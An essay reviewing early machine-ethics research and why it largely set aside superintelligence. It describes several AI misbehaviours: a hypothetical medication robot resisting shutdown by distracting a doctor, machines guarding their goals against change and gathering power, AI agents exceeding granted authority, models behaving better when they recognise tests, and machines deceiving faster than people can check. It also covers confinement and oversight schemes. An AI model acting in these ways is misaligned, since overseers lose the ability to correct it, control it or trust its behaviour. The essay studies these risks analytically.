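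Shulman and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the problem before they know when they will need the answer. If an intelligence explosion has even a modest chance of happening and would leave no time to prepare, early work could be worthwhile. But this argument requires that researchers can make useful progress without such a machine to study, and Shulman and colleagues don't show that they can.

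Wallach's argument for gradual progress has a different weakness. He inferred from the number of unsolved problems that people would have many opportunities to stop or adjust. This follows if people solve the problems one at a time, but if machines begin to solve them, the number remaining is a much less reliable guide to how much time is left.

Allen and colleagues were more cautious, claiming only that the small steps might eventually produce full AI. They recommended giving people a larger part in machines' decisions if artificial moral agents couldn't be developed or managed well enough. The recommendation suits hospital robots, but it would come too late once people could no longer intervene in a machine's decisions.

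### Fixed responses and choice machines

Shulman and colleagues thought a machine built without the four assumptions would need a different kind of architecture. They took their terms from Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines.

A situation-action machine has rules that specify what to do in each situation. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview in *Reason*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares these rules to a list that a person carries in his wallet. When the person has to make an important decision, he finds the matching conditions and does what the list says, without knowing why.

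A choice machine works out what would happen if it took each action and chooses the one whose outcome it values most. Drescher imagines a simple creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It assigns a positive value to eating the fruit and a negative value to falling, so it moves towards the fruit. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine gives each action a score:

expected value = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

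Most of the systems fall between the two. JEREMY, the Andersons' utilitarian program, did a sum of this kind, but its user had to predict the outcomes. Arkin's governor predicts the damage from different weapons and positions, but it stops at the first option that satisfies fixed limits. The hospital robots are closer to situation-action machines because their code specifies which actions they must perform or avoid.

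The word "explicit" can be confusing here, because MedEthEx is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense but doesn't represent the value of a patient's life or predict what will happen to him. Shulman and colleagues obscure this by describing a field divided over whether to go beyond implicit agents to full ones. They leave out the explicit agents in between, which the Andersons were trying to build.

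They defend choice machines by arguing that a fixed response is only as good as the designer's forecast of the situation. A choice machine can evaluate a new situation by the same values as an old one. In the earlier example of the medicine in the tea, a choice machine whose values included the patient's health, his trust and his control over his own body could reject the trick even if nobody had listed it.

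But a choice machine that cared only about his health might use the trick as soon as it discovered it. Shulman and colleagues therefore require values that "fully reflect those of humanity", which is very demanding. They admit that people can't identify the causes of their moral intuitions by introspection, so designers can't simply write the values down.

Their companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), makes the task look harder still. It describes many "free variables" in theories that judge actions by their outcomes, meaning details on which people's intuitions conflict. A designer of care robots would soon face questions such as how many mild headaches are as bad as one stroke, or whether a day of pain matters less to a patient who won't remember it. A choice machine needs answers to these questions, or some way of acting without them.

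A bounded machine may be safer without values over outcomes, partly because people can predict it more easily. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* allows that rule-following machines seem safer for this reason, although it goes on to favour a theory based on satisfying preferences. A doctor can read EthEl's clauses and work out when it will call her, but she would find it much harder to predict a robot that considered every possible way of keeping her patient healthy.

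A choice machine might also resist correction. Suppose a doctor wants to switch off a reminder robot for an hour to repair it. EthEl has no option to prevent this and no score for it. A choice machine designed to consider only the patient's health might calculate a 5% chance that the patient will miss a dose in that hour. If a missed dose counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.5. If distracting the doctor counts as a loss of only 0.1, the machine would distract her. The designers could add a value for letting people switch the machine off, but they would have to think of this and give it enough weight.

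Shulman and colleagues could reply that they never recommended choice machines for handing out medicine. They were discussing machines whose situations people can't keep fixed, and the retrained reminder robot shows that a fixed rule isn't safe for those machines either. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can keep a machine bounded. EthEl's narrowness protects patients, and a richer set of values adds risk, as long as people can maintain those bounds. If they can't, the protection will disappear along with the narrowness, and the machine's values will matter a great deal.

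Even for machines of the second kind, the paper doesn't establish its conclusion that a choice machine with humanity's full values is the only alternative to fixed responses. It gives good reasons why fixed responses would be inadequate, but Shulman and colleagues don't consider a machine that has explicit values and lets people correct them. Such a machine would combine some of the advantages of both designs.

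### The assumptions in 2025 and 2026

The assumption that people alone design the machines has weakened most. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The company used its own models to make this estimate, so it needs outside confirmation.

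OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

A model that helps write its successor's code is changing a different machine, not freely rewriting its own goals, and people can inspect the result before they use it. But the question of whether a system's values will survive the change now applies to a whole series of models, whereas the Andersons could write a fixed principle into EthEl's code and know that no machine would write the next version.

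People still have more power than their AI systems, but they can't assume that the systems will stay within their permissions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which AI agents had exceeded the authority people gave them. An agent can do this without being stronger than the people in charge, so the incidents don't necessarily mean that people have lost control of AI in general. But they show that a list of permitted actions offers little protection unless something enforces it. EthEl's designers didn't have to add enforcement, because their robot was capable of only the permitted actions.

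The assumption about testing faces a difficulty that didn't arise with the early systems, because language models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

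Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models were less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they recognised that someone was evaluating them. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use, even if the test reproduces the task exactly. The Andersons' later robot could not have recognised a test from any of its ten perceptions.

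The assumption of small, supervised steps has held up better. Although AI systems now do much of the coding and some of the research, developers have found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which is evidence against the claim that an intelligence explosion has already begun. Writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to choose good questions, wait for experiments and check the results. The finding is weaker evidence about the future, because the share of research that AI systems lead could keep growing, and their supervisors would then have more work to check in the same amount of time.

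## Whether the chosen applications kept superintelligence out of the field

The early systems relied on conditions that a superintelligence would not meet, but this doesn't explain why their designers wrote so little about superintelligence. Someone who works on medicine reminders may never think of a machine that rewrites itself, or may decide that nobody can build one or that the question can wait. The organisers of the 2005 symposium had at least one chance to include the subject, but they rejected a paper about it.

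### Hibbard's rejected paper

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison treated ethics as a social contract that has gradually become more equal, partly because people are about equally intelligent. He expected an intelligence explosion to upset this balance. Machines could do every job better and more cheaply, and people who wanted to rule would try to control them. A human can know about 200 people well, but Hibbard thought a machine might know everyone in the world and use that knowledge to manipulate politics and the economy.

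Hibbard described a mind as a set of processes that learn from rewards. Each process has a discount rate, which determines how much a future reward counts compared with an immediate one. It also learns a model of the world and uses it to work out which actions led to which rewards. People cannot change the rewards that evolution gave them, but designers can choose a machine's. Hibbard wanted them to choose the long-term happiness of all humans as the reward.

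A machine that discounts the future too steeply could pander to people. Suppose an addictive game would give someone 5 points of pleasure now but take away 10 points of happiness in ten years. If the machine discounts by 10% a year, it counts the future loss as 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 points, and gives her the game. If it discounts by only 1% a year, it counts the loss as about 9 points and doesn't give her the game.

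When people's interests conflict, Hibbard's machine would help the least happy first, following the philosopher John Rawls. Hibbard noticed that this could give the machine a reason to kill someone. Suppose three people score 6, 5 and −9 on a scale from −10 to 10. If the dead no longer count, killing the third person raises the lowest score from −9 to 5. Hibbard's solution was to keep counting a dead person at the worst possible score. But if the machine considers only the lowest score, a single death fixes that score at −10, whatever the machine does for the living. It would need a further rule to make it move on to the next person it can help.

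Hibbard also let the machine add computing power only if its model predicted that the improvement would make people happier overall. The rule has a weakness, since the machine makes the prediction itself. But it does require the machine to judge changes to itself by their effects on people, which the self-editing reminder robot in the earlier thought experiment never did.

In the rest of the paper, Hibbard argued for a public movement, like the one for consumer safety, to demand regulation of the values of intelligent machines. He opposed a ban because he thought outlaws would ignore it, and because regulated superintelligent machines could help detect illegal ones.

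### The review

Hibbard published the criticism he received, with his replies, alongside his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. One reviewer found "too many false or questionable statements" in the paper. The reviewer denied that intelligence is the ultimate source of power, doubted that society is becoming more equal, and pointed out that few ethicists would settle a moral dispute by a vote. The reviewer also asked why intelligent machines would value everyone's happiness. Hibbard answered that he was prescribing this, not predicting it. That is true of the paper as a whole, although one sentence reads like a prediction.

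The reviewer criticised the paper's arguments, but didn't object that superintelligence is impossible or that it didn't belong at the symposium, and the organisers still offered Hibbard a poster. This is Hibbard's own account, and he thought the reviewing was poor, so it can't establish what the organisers were thinking. But the published comments don't support the idea that the organisers rejected the paper because of its subject.

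Hibbard also complained that every symposium paper on implementing machine ethics used logic, except one by Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network on ethical cases. He exaggerated, since the contents listed by AAAI (2005) include a utilitarian robot called Utilibot and a paper on what statistics could do for ethics, and the Andersons' JEREMY multiplied and added numbers. His complaint about reinforcement learning is fairer, since none of the main systems from those years learned its ethics from rewards.

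He thought this mattered because an intelligent machine has to learn its own model of the world, and that model could override ethical rules written directly in logic. The self-editing reminder robot failed in a similar way, because a learned estimate defeated a principle that never changed.

Hibbard didn't convince researchers who did study superintelligence either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on making such a machine friendly, cited an earlier article of Hibbard's as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Other critics said that a machine rewarded for human happiness would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would be better than people at telling a person from a doll. This is a good answer about dolls, but a machine that recognised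 people correctly could still drug them until they were satisfied for life.

### Bringsjord's reply to Bill Joy

The symposium did accept a paper about the danger of intelligent machines, but Selmer Bringsjord, who led the Rensselaer work on provably ethical robots, wrote it to dismiss the danger. He was answering Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy wanted society to give up the most dangerous of these technologies.

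Joy's essay includes an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that supposes machines can do everything better than people. If people let the machines make all the decisions, he argues, humanity's fate will depend on the machines. People could give up power without meaning to, by accepting one machine decision after another because the results are better, until society is too complicated for them to run and switching off the machines would be suicide. If people keep control, it will belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs everyone else.

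Bringsjord called this argument fallacious. He thought people should fear what others might do with robots, not the robots themselves. He had argued for years against computationalism, the view that human minds are a kind of computer, and he added a new argument in the journal version of his paper. If computationalism were true, he argued, the world's best researchers should succeed in building a machine with human mental powers after some number of years. They had been trying since 1950, but no machine could yet talk as well as a sharp toddler. He thought 50 years was long enough to conclude that computationalism is false.

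Failure after 50 years is weak evidence that the task can't be done, because researchers will also have failed by then if it takes 80. Bringsjord's toddler example is also out of date, because language models now hold much better conversations than a toddler can. He could reply that conversation isn't consciousness, which he thought nobody had begun to explain in machine terms. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to make decisions that people come to depend on.

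In his 2006 talk, Bringsjord placed chess, swimming and flying within the limit of what an ordinary computer can calculate, and ethical reasoning beyond it. If he is right, no amount of self-improvement would turn a program into a complete ethical reasoner, and people would always have to help. This isn't reassuring about superintelligence, because it would mean that a machine could become extremely good at planning while remaining unable to work out for itself what it ought to do.

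Despite his doubts, Bringsjord considered the possibility of a robot takeover. In the article on their hospital robots, he and his colleagues cited Joy's prediction that AI will produce powerful, immoral robots. They saw no reason why people couldn't engineer the future to prevent "malicious robots taking over the world", and they offered their logic as the way to do it. Bringsjord also praised symposium talks by James Moor and the philosopher Steve Torrance, in which both supposed that human-level robots would eventually arrive.

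### Whether an ethical machine could turn unethical

The case for machine ethics drew on fear of intelligent machines from the start. AAAI's description of the symposium suggests that all such fear may come from the idea of autonomous machines without an ethical dimension. In 2007 the Andersons wrote that the future of AI might depend on whether researchers could build in safeguards. They also named Joy and called machine ethics a more realistic solution than giving up the technology.

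In the same article, the Andersons asked whether a machine might begin by behaving ethically and then start behaving unethically to gain advantages for itself, a question that seems to belong to the literature on superintelligence. They thought this worry came from experience with people, who often favour themselves despite having learned ethical principles. They cited the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who suggested that humans may have evolved a tendency towards unethical behaviour because it helped them survive. A machine wouldn't have to inherit this tendency. If its designers gave it people's good qualities and the principles of the best ethicists, it could be what Dietrich called "humans 2.0".

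The Andersons admitted that this might not satisfy everyone. They added that society might be unable to stop all research on autonomous intelligent machines, in which case it would need principles ready to put into them.

A machine without selfish desires avoids one kind of failure. EthEl has no desire for money or status, so it won't neglect a patient to get them. But an unselfish machine can still gather power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's paperclip maker is unselfish in this sense, yet it would take resources from people and resist repair.

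A better argument for the Andersons' conclusion was already available in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which held that a machine has reason to preserve its top goal. Yampolskiy and Fox illustrate the point with an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that made him want to, knowing it would probably lead to deaths. A machine with thoroughly good goals would refuse to have them changed for the same reason, but so would a machine with incomplete goals. A superintelligence with only the three duties of the Andersons' reminder robot could keep them faithfully and still have no regard for anyone's privacy.

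### Self-improving machines in the Cambridge volume

The Andersons edited the collection *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011). Their introduction defines the field as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas they might encounter. The definition does not limit how intelligent the machines can be. The collection includes two pieces by J. Storrs Hall, a researcher in nanotechnology and AI. One is a reprint of *Ethics for Machines* (2000), which begins with Asimov's First Law. The other, *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011), appears in a part called "Visions for Machine Ethics".

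In that chapter Hall uses a simple model of an AI's mind, with a world model that contains what the AI knows and predicts the effects of its actions, and a utility function that ranks possible states of the world. Hall concedes that the two would be intertwined in any real AI, and that only programs for narrow subjects such as chess had fully separated them. He still recommends building AIs to match this simple model as closely as possible. An AI whose preferences don't fit a single scale can accept a series of trades, preferring each one, and end up worse off by its own standards.

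The Andersons' own decision principle can produce such preferences. MedEthEx never encounters the problem, because it compares only two actions. But suppose a more capable robot used the same four clauses to choose among three ways of treating a patient who refuses medicine, and scored them on the full scale from −2 to 2:

| Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
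| Leave him alone | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep pressing him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug him secretly | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Pressing the patient minus leaving him alone is (2, 0, −2), which satisfies the harm clause. Drugging him minus pressing him gives the same difference. But leaving him alone minus drugging him is (−4, 0, 4), which satisfies the full autonomy clause. None of the reverse comparisons satisfies any clause. The robot therefore prefers pressing to leaving, drugging to pressing, and leaving to drugging. If each switch between options used a little battery power, the robot could run down its battery without doing anything for the patient.

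A designer could avoid this with a rule for breaking circles or a single scale like Hall's. She could also check every combination in advance for a robot with six known actions, but not for a machine that kept inventing new ones, so Hall's recommendation matters more as machines improve themselves.

His division of the mind also suggests a safeguard, letting the machine improve its world model but not its utility function. This would prevent only some failures. The reminder robot that lowered its estimate of harm had changed only its beliefs about the medicine, and it still called the doctor too late.

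In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall argued optimistically that people have become morally better as they have become smarter, and that AIs would do the same. He disagreed with people who expect a "hard takeoff", in which they imagine a psychopathic AI suddenly becoming superhuman and dominating the world. In a 2006 lecture, he said it was reasonable to expect that within 50 years AIs would be the only really moral creatures, and that people would learn morals from them.

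Hall's evidence included the finding that criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that this finding is about people and may depend on how human brains and societies work, so it provides little reason to expect a very capable machine to be honest. They are right, but Hall also had a better argument, which Yampolskiy and Fox describe. While AIs are still weak, people could give them incentives to adopt a benevolent disposition that others can verify, and could keep checking it as the AIs grow stronger. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that this fails if a machine learns to deceive people faster than they improve at checking it.

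Wendell Wallach, who had already called for safeguards on machines that could change themselves, expanded on his approach with Colin Allen in *Moral Machines* (2009). Muehlhauser and Helm support their own case with the book's example of how even a single rule against harming humans can conflict with itself, because every available action, including doing nothing, may harm someone.

### Why ethics for limited machines may not extend to superintelligence

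Muehlhauser and Helm, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in 50 years and demand a set of moral principles. The genie will enforce those principles throughout the universe forever, exactly as written. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows instructions too literally.

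They expect a superintelligence to resemble the genie in two ways. It would be powerful enough to achieve its goals by methods nobody expected, and it would lack the common sense that lets people interpret each other's instructions. Under these conditions, familiar moral theories lead to disaster:

| Goal given to the machine | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one very pleasant experience |
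| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground |

A sufficiently powerful machine with the goal of satisfying people's preferences might do so by changing them. These preferences are often inconsistent, and satisfying one person's can mean frustrating another's, so changing what people want might be easier than building a world that suits them all.

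The example also shows why a simple theory caused no trouble in JEREMY. Suppose the resources that support one very happy person could run 1,000 digital minds, each just as happy. On JEREMY's scale, the person scores 2 and the digital minds score 2,000, so the theory favours replacing the person. JEREMY was safe largely because its user had to think of the actions, so the program would never suggest this one.

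The reminder robot's duties have the same weakness. They conflict only because patients sometimes refuse their medicine. A machine that could remove a patient's wish to refuse would satisfy all three duties. The medicine would prevent the harm and provide the benefit, and there would be no refusal to respect. An ethicist could add a duty against tampering with what people want, but she would have to foresee the problem before the machine found this solution.

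The thought experiment is persuasive about a machine that nobody can correct, but less so about machines in general, because it assumes that the genie refuses to accept changes. Muehlhauser and Helm justify this assumption by arguing that a self-improving machine could become too powerful to stop. If they are wrong, people can repair a machine's bad moral theory, as Moor expected. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest basing a machine's goals on what people would want under ideal conditions, for example if they knew more and reasoned better. They call this promising, but designers would still have the difficult job of specifying which conditions are ideal.

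Yampolskiy and Fox criticise machine ethics more directly, writing that it discusses machines of roughly human intelligence or below and that most of its papers only argue about which school of ethics to program. The first claim is largely right, but the second is unfair to the work on MedEthEx, GenEth and SIROCCO, three programs whose designers tested them against expert judgement.

But Yampolskiy and Fox also object that those tests show only that a machine can predict people's answers to moral questions, not that it will act on them. GenEth's success in the Andersons' "Ethical Turing Test" was good evidence of how it would act, since the program simply applied its rules. A superintelligence could give the same answers because it knew what the ethicists wanted to hear.

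They also argue that a smarter machine could get around any simple constraint. They propose instead a discipline of safety engineering that would try to build machines with provably lasting values. Until then, they suggest confining the machine and asking it only "safe questions", which have a fixed list of answers.

In one example, a scientist has found two possible cures for a cancer, and each would take three years to develop and test. She asks the machine which to try first. If exactly one works, a good answer gives her a cure in three years and a bad one in six. People designed both cures, so the machine can't use them to trick her, and its answer contains so little information that it could hardly hide a message there.

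This arrangement is surprisingly similar to MedEthEx. In both, a person defines two options, the machine recommends one, and the person decides what to do. Yampolskiy and Fox consider confinement a stopgap that might fail against a superintelligence, but they chose a bounded setting as a practical safeguard, much like the ones machine ethicists had been using.

### The case for starting with machines that exist

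Machine ethicists had good reasons to work on limited machines, most obviously that those machines were already affecting people. A robot can give a patient the wrong medicine without being superintelligent. In Scientific American, the Andersons argued that designers can't anticipate every decision a robot will face. If designers instead barred it from doing anything ethically questionable, people could lose a lot of useful help. An explicit ethical principle was meant to avoid both problems.

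Working on a real task also exposes mistakes that general discussion can miss. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that AI "makes philosophy honest", and the Andersons agreed, since a programmer can't leave an ethical theory vague. A later example is the medical adviser METHAD, which at first gave too little weight to patients' autonomy. Muehlhauser and Helm worry about a larger version of this problem, in which a machine learns only some of what people value. METHAD's designers found the error by testing the program, but nobody could test the Golem Genie in a comparable way.

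Ethicists are also more likely to agree about these tasks. The Andersons thought people would agree more easily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. All five ethicists who took the GenEth test could judge a medication reminder, but they probably would not have reached a majority on what a machine should do with the whole universe.

The weakness in this case is that a lesson about a limited machine may not apply to a stronger one. METHAD's designers could reduce its error because it had no way to hide its mistakes or resist correction. Engineers who learn only from such machines may become good at a kind of repair that fails on stronger machines, where they need it most. This is a reason for some people to study superintelligence while others keep working on care robots. Yampolskiy and Fox themselves think that ordinary morality, law and trade may be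 enough while machines are close to human level.

Machine ethicists mostly worked on current applications, while a different group concentrated on the risks of very advanced AI. The two groups were not completely separate. Moor co-edited a collection on the intelligence explosion that included Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, and in 2012 Torrance wrote that the literature on superintelligent AI made work in machine ethics seem more urgent.

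### Three explanations

The field's relative silence about superintelligence has at least three possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Texts that fit | Texts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings hid the question | The founders don't mention takeover or machines that change, and outsiders have to raise the subject | Veruggio's safeguards, which protect robots from malicious people but not from themselves | AAAI's description, the Andersons in 2007, Bringsjord's reply to Joy |
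| Doubt about machine intelligence produced both the settings and the silence | Sceptics choose narrow jobs and dismiss the danger, and believers write about superintelligence | Bringsjord's arguments against computationalism | The Andersons, who took autonomous intelligent machines seriously but built a reminder robot |
| Researchers knew of the question and preferred near-term work | They mention the danger, give a reason for setting it aside, and leave some room for it | Allen and colleagues, Wallach, the Andersons' inclusion of Hall | Bringsjord, who thought the danger itself was unreal |

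The idea that the chosen applications kept researchers from noticing the question of superintelligence is the weakest of these, at least in its simple form. Smit had edited the volume containing Bostrom's paper before she helped write *Why Machine Ethics?*, so she already knew of the subject. An interest in practical applications didn't rule out thinking about superintelligence either. Hibbard wrote about Future Combat Systems, the same Army programme that the Andersons used as evidence that dangerous machines were near, and went on to argue that intelligent weapons would eventually let a small group rule without needing citizens to serve as soldiers.

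Doubt about machine intelligence explains well why Bringsjord left superintelligence out of his work. He published a book on what robots can and can't be in 1992, long before he designed rules for hospital robots, so his scepticism didn't come from the hospital project. But his doubt didn't limit him to modest applications, since he imagined robots running much of a hospital, fighting wars and enforcing the law. Wallach doubted only that human-level machines would come soon, so near-term work looked to him like the better use of his time.

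Wallach's view therefore combines doubt with a judgement about priorities, and the same seems true of Allen and colleagues, who mentioned the fear of a takeover and then turned to the next steps in existing technology. The priorities explanation fits the most texts. Its main problem is that a published reason may not be the real one. Researchers also need money, and the US Army funded Arkin's governor, while a US Air Force laboratory supported the Rensselaer article. Such sponsors may have encouraged researchers to choose practical problems, whatever they thought about the distant future.

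The chosen applications probably affected what researchers said about superintelligence more than whether they raised it. Moor assumed that people could repair a robot that behaved badly, and the Andersons assumed that an ethical machine would go wrong only if it became selfish. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, because its designers can switch it off and it has little to gain by misbehaving. Neither covers a powerful machine that works exactly as designed but pursues an incomplete goal. Hibbard and Hall, who started with more capable machines, spent much more time on what those machines should value, although both were probably too confident about the result.
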